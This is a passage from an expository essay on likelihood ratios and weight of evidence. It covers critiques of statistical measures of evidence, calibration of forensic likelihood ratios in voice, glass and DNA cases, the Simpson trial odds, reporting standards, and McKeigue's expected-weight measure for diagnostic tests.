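Idempotence supplies the kind of frequency argument that he wanted. If we fix the two hypotheses about the tanks in advance, we can imagine 1,000 wars in which the enemy made 2,176 tanks and 1,000 in which it made 3,000. The captured tank has a number of 2176 or below in all of the first thousand wars and in about 725 of the second thousand. Every such capture has a ratio of 1.38, which is 1,000 divided by 725. If we fix two hypotheses about the grating and repeat the measurement, a ratio of 1.38 again turns up 1.38 times as often under the better-supported hypothesis as under the other. In both problems, someone who starts from even odds, gets this ratio and favours the better-supported hypothesis will be right 58 per cent of the time. A calibrated ratio of 10 likewise multiplies the odds by 10,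 whether it comes from tanks, gratings or dice.

This reply requires hypotheses fixed in advance, and Hacking's example does not quite have them, because nobody would have singled out 2,176 before capturing the tank. Suppose an analyst always compares "the enemy made as many tanks as the number we captured" with "the enemy made 3,000". If the enemy did make 3,000, the analyst's ratios average 8.6, whereas true likelihood ratios would average 1. For the grating, the same practice gives an infinite average. Ratios for hypotheses chosen to fit the data are not calibrated and are inflated by different amounts in different problems, so Hacking's intuition is sound for ratios of this kind.

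Even for fixed hypotheses, the reply shows only that equal ratios multiply the odds by the same factor. Someone who thinks "support" means more than this can still deny that equal ratios represent equal support.

### Vieland's alternative

Vieland wants a scale of evidence that works without initial odds and for composite hypotheses. She compares the likelihood ratio to the volume of mercury in a thermometer marked only in units of volume. Volume alone does not determine temperature, because pressure also matters, and she thinks evidence likewise depends on at least two measurable things.

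Her example is a coin that is either fair or biased towards tails to an unknown degree. Each chance of heads below one half has its own likelihood ratio against the fair coin, so the evidence is a curve, which we need to reduce to a single number. The usual choice is the curve's peak value. She rejects this because the peak value can never favour the fair coin, and because it grows with every unknown quantity the analyst fits to the data.

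She proposes dividing the peak by the area under the curve, and calls the result RLR. She chose it because it matches several intuitions about evidence. For example, the evidence should grow with the number of tosses if the share of heads stays the same, but each new toss should add less than the one before. After 100 tails in a row, she writes, another tail hardly changes our sense of the evidence.

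That last intuition seems to be about probability. If every degree of bias towards tails is equally probable, the 101st tail still adds almost 3 decibans, but it hardly changes our opinion because the probability that the coin is biased is already close to 1.

We can check RLR like any other reported ratio. Suppose half the coins in a large collection are fair and half are biased towards tails, with every degree of bias equally common. The Bayes factor is then the average height of the curve.

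| Tosses | Heads | Peak | Bayes factor for bias | RLR | Share of such coins that are biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 5.4 | 27% |

RLR does not measure how far to move the odds. It is higher for 6 heads in 20 tosses than for 2 in 10, although a smaller share of the coins that give 6 in 20 are biased. It is higher still for 5 heads in 10, where the evidence favours the fair coin. For a given number of tosses, RLR is smallest near the point where the evidence switches from favouring one hypothesis to favouring the other, so the reader must work out the direction separately. RLR is of no use for two simple hypotheses, because a single likelihood ratio has no curve to measure.

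Vieland described RLR only as a first, uncalibrated instrument, like the early devices that registered heat without a proper scale, and did not intend it as a multiplier of odds. The Bayes factors in the table also depend on the assumption that every degree of bias is equally common, the kind of assumption she hoped to avoid. In *Measurement of Evidence and Evidence of Measurement*, she looked for an absolute scale in parallels between thermodynamics and the theory of evidence.

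Vieland and Seok (2023), in *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, returned to the question of where such a scale should start. The logarithm of a Bayes factor is zero both when there are no data and when a large amount of data is perfectly balanced between the hypotheses. Vieland and Seok suspect these are different states. RLR distinguishes them, because its value at the balance point rises with the number of tosses. They concede that settling the matter would take a theory of statistical evidence that does not yet exist.

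The distinction is real and resembles the one Keynes drew between the balance of the evidence and its amount. For updating odds, though, the two states are equivalent because both leave the odds unchanged. The weight of evidence also has the constant unit that Vieland and Seok ask for, as long as the hypotheses fix the probabilities. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26 anywhere on the scale, and evidence worth 20 decibans is twice as strong as evidence worth 10 in the sense that it has the same effect as two independent pieces worth 10 each.

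## Calibrated likelihood ratios in courts and medicine

The odds form of Bayes' rule suggests how to divide the work in a trial. A forensic expert reports the likelihood ratio of the findings, and the court supplies the initial odds. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, an article for pathologists and anthropologists, explains that the initial odds depend on all the information outside the expert's evidence, so estimating them would take experts beyond their field. Stating the final odds would also take experts beyond their field, because the final odds depend on the initial odds.

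If an expert compares two voice recordings and reports a likelihood ratio of 210 in favour of the same speaker, a judge who had put the odds of a match at 1 to 10 should move to 21 to 1, and a judge who started at 1 to 1,000 should move to about 1 to 5.

Reading the likelihood ratio of 210 as the odds that the accused is the speaker is called the prosecutor's fallacy. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), experts in England and Wales should guard against it with a standard paragraph in their reports. The paragraph explains that findings can be more probable under one hypothesis even when that hypothesis is not the more likely one.

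### From a recording to a report

The figure of 210 comes from a worked case in the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). A man phoned a call centre on behalf of a terrorist organisation and warned that a van full of explosives stood outside an airport terminal. The bomb exploded when he said it would, and police arrested a suspect six days later. The laboratory received a recording of the warning and recordings of the suspect's phone calls from prison, which police had tapped with a judge's permission.

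The analysts built a statistical model of the suspect's voice from the prison calls. They used recordings of other people to check that differences between the phone channels would not distort the comparison. The software scored the warning against the model, and the laboratory assigned that score a likelihood ratio of about 210, or 23 decibans. H1 was that the caller was the suspect, and H2 was that he was an unknown person recorded in similar acoustic conditions. The expert reported "moderately strong support" for H1, explained that this meant a ratio between 100 and 1,000, and added that new facts about the case could change the conclusion.

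The laboratory can't report the software's score directly. Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that a typical model of a voice may have 85,988 values to estimate, and analysts seldom have enough recordings to estimate them well. Analysts therefore calibrate the score on pairs of recordings whose speakers they know.

Those pairs have to resemble the pair in the case. Casework recordings are often poor and often differ from each other in quality, as Morrison and Enzinger (2019) note in *Introduction to forensic voice comparison*. For the airport case, one recording in each pair should sound like a warning over a mobile phone and the other like a tapped prison call. The laboratory in the example cites evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 2001 and 2008 as evidence that its system works. Those tests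 can show that the system separates speakers well, but not that 210 is the right number for these two recordings.

### Choosing the alternative

The likelihood ratio depends on the relevant population, which is the set of people who could be the source if H1 is false. For example, "an unknown person" could mean any man in the country or any man with the caller's accent.

Suppose that 10,000 men could have made the call and that 1,000 of them, including the suspect, have the caller's regional accent. A score as high as the suspect's is 21 times as likely if he made the call as if another man with the accent did, and men without the accent almost never score that high. The likelihood ratio is 21 against a man with the accent, but 210 against a man drawn from all 10,000. Both ratios are correct. A juror who starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 and multiplies by 21 reaches the same final odds, 0.021,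 as one who starts from 1 to 10,000 and multiplies by 210. But a juror who has already narrowed the field to men with the accent, and then multiplies by 210, counts the accent twice and gets odds ten times too high.

ENFSI's glass case shows how much can depend on such choices. A burglar broke a window, and the laboratory found two groups of glass fragments on a suspect's coat. A large group of six matched the window, and a small group of two did not. The ratio compares "he broke the window" with "he had nothing to do with it":

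LR = (0.26 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.009) ≈ 2,000

If the suspect broke the window, he already had one unrelated group of glass on his coat (probability 0.26) and picked up a large group from the window that stayed there until the examination (0.8). If he was not involved, he had two unrelated groups (0.12), one of which was large (0.05) and happened to match (0.009). Either group could have been the matching one, which is why there is a factor of 2.

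The 0.8 is the scientist's judgement. The 0.009 comes from the laboratory's database, in which 19 of 2,326 glass samples had these properties. The other three numbers come from a survey of people suspected of crimes, 60 per cent of whom had glass on their clothes. A survey of the general public would probably find less glass and so give a higher ratio. The right survey depends partly on why the police examined this man's coat. ENFSI also warns experts against choosing the alternative that produces the largest ratio. It says that "he has nothing to do with it" may be such an alternative, although its own glass case uses it.

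A likelihood ratio can also be very large but irrelevant to the question in dispute. In another ENFSI example, an examiner finds a large amount of a victim's DNA on the hands of a man accused of sexually assaulting her. He says it got there through ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is hers, so a ratio in the millions supporting that would add nothing. The court needs to know how much more probable that amount of DNA is after an assault than after social contact, even though the data for estimating this are much weaker.

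### Battering and murder in the Simpson trial

In 1995 O. J. Simpson was tried for murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. The prosecution presented evidence that he had battered her. Alan Dershowitz, one of his lawyers, argued that this was weak evidence because fewer than one in a thousand men who batter their wives go on to murder them. Good replied in *Nature* that the jury already knew the woman had been murdered, and that given this, the odds that the husband did it are near 10 to 1.

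Dershowitz's figure implies that husbands kill up to 100 of every 100,000 battered wives. Suppose that they kill 100 and other people kill 10. Then husbands killed 100 of the 110 murdered women, which gives odds of 10 to 1. The other 99,890 women make Dershowitz's probability small, but they are irrelevant because they were not murdered.

The 10 to 1 odds are sensitive to both rates. If only one batterer in 2,500 kills his wife, the odds fall to 4 to 1. If instead other people kill one battered wife in 2,000, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The two rates must also cover the same period. But no plausible figures bring the odds close to Dershowitz's one in a thousand.

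These are final odds, which combine the battering with the frequency of murder by husbands in general. To isolate the weight of the battering, suppose that 5 per cent of wives are battered and that husbands commit half the murders of wives who were not battered. At the rates above, among a million wives, 50,000 are battered, of whom husbands kill 50 and other people kill 5. Of the remaining 950,000, husbands kill 95 and other people kill 95. The odds that a murdered wife's husband killed her are therefore 145 to 100 before we know whether he battered her. He had battered her in 50 of the 145 cases where he was the killer and in 5 of the 100 where he was not, so the likelihood ratio is 6.9, or 8.4 decibans. Multiplying the prior odds of 1.45 by 6.9 gives the final odds of 10. On these figures, battering is useful evidence, about as strong as three sixes from the loaded die. The jury would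 still have to add the weight of the other evidence.

### What the standards ask for

ENFSI's guideline has four requirements for reports that assess the strength of findings. Balance means weighing the findings under at least two competing hypotheses, and an expert with no alternative hypothesis must decline to assess the strength of the findings. Logic means giving the probability of the findings under each hypothesis, never the probability of a hypothesis given the findings. Robustness means the reasoning should survive cross-examination, and transparency means readers should be able to see how the expert reached the conclusion.

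In cases where the question is what somebody did, experts should also assign probabilities to the possible findings, at least to within an order of magnitude, before they examine the items, because someone who already knows the result might choose numbers to suit it. Experts can express the conclusion in words, but they must base the words on the likelihood ratio and indicate its order of magnitude.

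In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published Part 4 of *Forensic sciences*, which sets requirements for interpretation in every forensic discipline. It covers four kinds of opinion: likelihood ratios, categorical opinions, explanations and estimates. These opinions can come from a statistical model or directly from human judgement, so a laboratory could follow the standard while relying on an examiner's judgement. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) advises laboratories that want to meet the standard using methods they have calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

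The guidance from the Forensic Science Regulator, published in January 2026, ties the form of the report to the quality of the data.

| Source of the probabilities | How the expert reports the ratio |
|---|---|
| Enough relevant data of good quality | A number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more and one if it is less |
| Limited data that another expert can inspect | An order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred", and a verbal equivalent |
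| The expert's experience alone | A description in words, with a warning that other experts may differ |

If an expert combines several sources, the least precise one determines the form of the conclusion. Nobody should convert a verbal conclusion back into a number. *Current state*, an article on assessing DNA that may have been transferred, points out that the ENFSI guideline is stricter because it requires experts to assign a numerical probability.

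The Regulator uses "calibration of expertise" to mean how closely an expert's opinions agree with those of other experts and with the expected answers in proficiency tests, which is a looser idea than calibrated likelihood ratios. Experts who all overstate the evidence by the same amount would agree with one another perfectly, and this seems to happen. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the view that they showed the same person, although the calculated likelihood ratio was about 27. On ENFSI's scale that is moderate support, and "strong" begins at 1,000. The Regulator also tells laboratories to check their data collections regularly against cases with known answers, which is closer to statistical calibration.

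### Calibrating with very few recordings

A laboratory may have only a few recordings like those in the case. Morrison and Poh consider 10 same-speaker scores that average 1 and 10 different-speaker scores that average -1, with a variance of 1 in each group. If the analyst treats these estimates as exact, the LLR of a score s is 2s, so a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 400 and a score of 5 has one of about 22,000. But with only 10 scores per group, each average could easily be wrong by 0.3 and the variance by a third.

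One solution is to average over all the means and variances that could have produced the 20 scores, giving more weight to those that fit better. The normal curves then become Student's t-distributions with 18 degrees of freedom, which are wider and have heavier tails. The ratio for a score of 3 falls from 400 to about 50, and the ratio for a score of 5 falls from 22,000 to about 70. Morrison and Poh use the term "shrinkage" for this movement towards 1.

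They also consider two other ways of achieving it. One caps the ratio at the value where a single misleading result of that size would make the system worse than one that always reports 1. The other adds a few invented data points, spread evenly over the scores, before fitting a logistic regression, which makes the fitted line less steep.

Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, explain what exactly we should average. Suppose that two models fit the calibration data equally well. Both give the observed score a probability of 0.1 under H1, but one gives it 0.001 under H2 and the other 0.01. Their ratios are 100 and 10. The correct ratio averages the probabilities first:

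0.1 / [(0.001 + 0.01)/2] = 18

Averaging the two ratios would give 55, and averaging their logarithms and converting back to a ratio would give 32. Good's rule for composite hypotheses gives the same answer, because uncertainty about the model makes both hypotheses composite.

Some laboratories would prefer to report the uncertainty, for example as a log-likelihood ratio with a standard deviation. Brümmer and Swart ask how a court should use the standard deviation. If the court takes the average of the logarithms as the weight of the evidence, it will multiply its odds by 32 in this example, when it should multiply them by 18. If it ignores the evidence because the spread is large, it will leave its odds unchanged. The court can update its odds correctly only with the single averaged ratio.

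Brümmer and Swart tested the method on scores from a 2012 speaker-recognition evaluation. They calibrated the system on three recordings per speaker, using either three speakers (9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores) or ten (30 and 405), and repeated each test with 1,000 random choices of speakers. With three speakers, the averaged ratios led to clearly fewer wrong decisions than the usual method, which treats the best-fitting normal curves as exact. The gap narrowed with ten speakers. The usual method was overconfident when it had too little data, while the averaged ratios became stronger as data accumulated.

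Averaging needs a prior distribution for the unknown means and variances. Two analysts with different priors will get different ratios from the same 20 scores, though the difference shrinks as data accumulate. Averaging also doesn't correct for differences between the calibration recordings and those in the case. In Brümmer and Swart's experiment, the scores had shifted slightly between the earlier recordings and the 2012 test, and neither method corrected for this.

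In DNA work, experts commonly report the end of an interval nearer to 1. If the interval runs from 100 to 10,000, they say "at least 100". This protects the accused in any single comparison, but the reported number is deliberately miscalibrated. If an expert reported five independent ratios of 1,000 as 100 each, the combined ratio would be too low by a factor of 100,000. Morrison and Poh suggest that both camps adopt shrinkage and use measures of precision only to decide whether a system is good enough for casework.

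### Whose likelihood ratio?

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise their own odds using their own likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, argue that nothing in Bayesian decision theory justifies multiplying a juror's initial odds by an expert's ratio.

The two ratios can differ because the juror has other possibilities in mind. Suppose a juror in the airport case thinks that if the suspect did not make the call, there is a one in ten chance that his brother did. The brother's voice would get such a score half as often as the suspect's, and an unknown man's would get one 1/210 as often. The juror's ratio is then

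1 / (0.9/210 + 0.1/2) = 18

The expert's 210 is correct for an unknown man but far too high for this juror, and the expert cannot know about the one in ten.

The choice of statistical model can also change the ratio. Lund and Iyer take a textbook example in which ten glass fragments from a window and five from a suspect have nearly the same refractive index, the amount by which glass bends light. The usual analysis assumes that measurements from one window are normally distributed, and estimates how common such glass is by smoothing data from a survey of 2,269 samples. The ratio is about 200 with little smoothing and about 135 with the heaviest smoothing that still passes their test of fit. They also tried heavy-tailed and lopsided distributions that a sample of 49 fragments from one window could not rule out, and concluded that the assumptions can substantially change the reported ratio.

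The problem is worse for extreme scores. A simulated fingerprint study used 10,000 pairs of images from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. The highest score for different fingers was 36. A score of 37 therefore has an estimated probability of zero under H2, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite, but its true probability could be as high as 3 in 100,000.

Lund and Iyer propose that experts state which models they consider reasonable, calculate the likelihood ratio under each, and show how the range of results widens as they drop assumptions. They call this an uncertainty pyramid. They accept the likelihood ratio as one possible tool, provided experts report this information with it.

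Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) replied in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that the objection was a straw man, because nobody had recommended that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. Experts explain their ratios and lawyers cross-examine them, and jurors then accept, reject or modify what they have heard. Experts are also supposed to agree the hypotheses with both sides, ideally before they testify, which deals with possibilities like the brother. Gittelson and colleagues agreed that sensitivity analysis is good practice, but thought that varying the model for one data set often captures only a small part of the possible variation. They also worried about the practical effects of the paper they were answering, since someone had used its argument in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

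Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) replied differently in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a commentary with the same title as the paper it criticises. They repeated an argument of Good's that is simpler than his 1985 derivation. Suppose the findings have probability x under H1 and y under H2, and their value depends only on x and y. If an irrelevant event, such as a coin landing heads, is added to the findings, both probabilities halve, but the value of the evidence should not change. The same holds for an irrelevant event of any probability, so the value can depend only on the ratio x/y. This argument does not need the assumption of continuity that critics had questioned. It shows that one person's two probabilities should enter only as a ratio, but it does not answer Lund and Iyer's question of whose probabilities to use.

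Gittelson and colleagues are right that no one at a trial has to adopt the expert's ratio. But jurors who may modify the ratio need some idea of how much it depends on the expert's choices, and Lund and Iyer's range would give them one. The range is still useful if the expert averages over models, as Brümmer and Swart do, because the average depends on the weights that one analyst gives to the models. Lund and Iyer make this point about model averaging in general. Someone could use the range to decide whether to trust a ratio and a single averaged ratio to update their odds.

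Calibration narrows the disagreement further. If test cases show that a reported ratio of 210 is calibrated, and the jurors think those cases resemble this one, then 210 is also their own ratio for the report. This follows from a condition that Iyer later worked out with Jan Hannig. The jurors still have to judge the resemblance, and the brother needs a separate comparison. Extreme ratios also remain a problem, because no laboratory has enough test cases to check a ratio of a million by counting. In 2025, NIST held a workshop on communicating forensic findings to prepare for a review of the practice's scientific foundations.

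### Judging a medical test by its expected weight

Doctors can set initial odds more easily, because they can often start from how common a disease is among similar patients. Deciding whether a new test is worth adding to an existing one is harder for them. Researchers usually judge this by the increase in the area under the ROC curve, which can make a large gain in evidence look small.

McKeigue, in *Quantifying performance of a diagnostic test as the expected information for discrimination*, proposes replacing the area under the ROC curve with the expected weight of evidence. A prediction model gives each patient a probability of disease. The weight of evidence for that patient is the final log-odds minus the initial log-odds, and we reverse its sign if the patient turns out not to have the disease. Averaging these values over patients with and without the disease gives the test's expected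 weight of evidence in favour of the truth. Geneticists already used the same idea to plan studies of inherited disease, since their "lod score" is a weight of evidence in bans.

McKeigue's example is a study of people with bowel symptoms, of whom 101 had colorectal cancer and 141 did not. All had taken the standard stool test for blood, and the researchers had also measured the bacteria in their stools. McKeigue fitted one model to the blood test alone and another to the blood test and 201 groups of bacteria. To avoid testing a model on the patients it was fitted to, he divided the patients into 40 parts and predicted who had cancer in each part using models fitted to the other 39.

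| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Expected weight (bits) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 0.892 | 3 | 8 |
| Blood test and bacteria | 0.932 | 6.5 | 91 |

The area rises by only 0.04, but the expected weight roughly doubles. The models' log-likelihoods on held-out patients differed by 60.2 bits, which is overwhelming evidence that including the bacteria improves the predictions.

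Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with such symptoms have cancer and that doctors examine the bowel of anyone whose risk is at least 1 per cent. A patient can then avoid the examination if the weight of evidence is below log₂(19/99), or -2.4 bits. McKeigue estimated that the combined test would put 88 per cent of people without cancer below this threshold, and 2 per cent of those with it. Out of 1,000 patients, 837 would avoid the examination, including one with cancer. A doctor could not work out these figures from the area under the ROC curve, 0.932, alone.

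The figure of 6.5 bits deserves some caution. If the weights were normally distributed, areas of 0.892 and 0.932 would correspond to 2.2 and 3.2 bits, so the doubling must be due in large part to patients with very large weights. A weight of 20 bits raises the average twice as much as a weight of 10, although a doctor would treat the two patients alike. A sample of 242 patients is also too small to check whether ratios of many thousands are right.

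The calibration of the extreme weights was also uncertain. A weight of -6 bits should be 1/64 as common among cancer patients as among the others, but in McKeigue's smoothed curves it was about 1/7 as common. He adjusted the curves until they satisfied idempotence. This is reasonable if the mismatch came from smoothing a few unusual patients, but if the model was overconfident, the adjustment would hide that. The adjustment raised the estimates of both the expected weight and the area.

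McKeigue accepts that the expected weight of evidence, unlike the area under the ROC curve, requires calibrated predictions, but he prefers it because the contributions of independent tests can be added together. Some rival measures are worse than either. For example, the net reclassification index can improve when researchers add a biomarker that contains no information.

Serious mistakes can still occur when the expected weight is high. For normally distributed weights with a mean of 4 bits, which corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, McKeigue calculates that 2 per cent of patients will get a ratio of more than 8 in favour of the wrong diagnosis. A hospital that adopts a test developed elsewhere will usually have to recalibrate it first. To correct for a different frequency of disease, it adds a constant to the log-odds so that the predicted number of cases matches the observed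 number. If the weights are too extreme, the hospital must also reduce the slope, which requires data from patients with known diagnoses.
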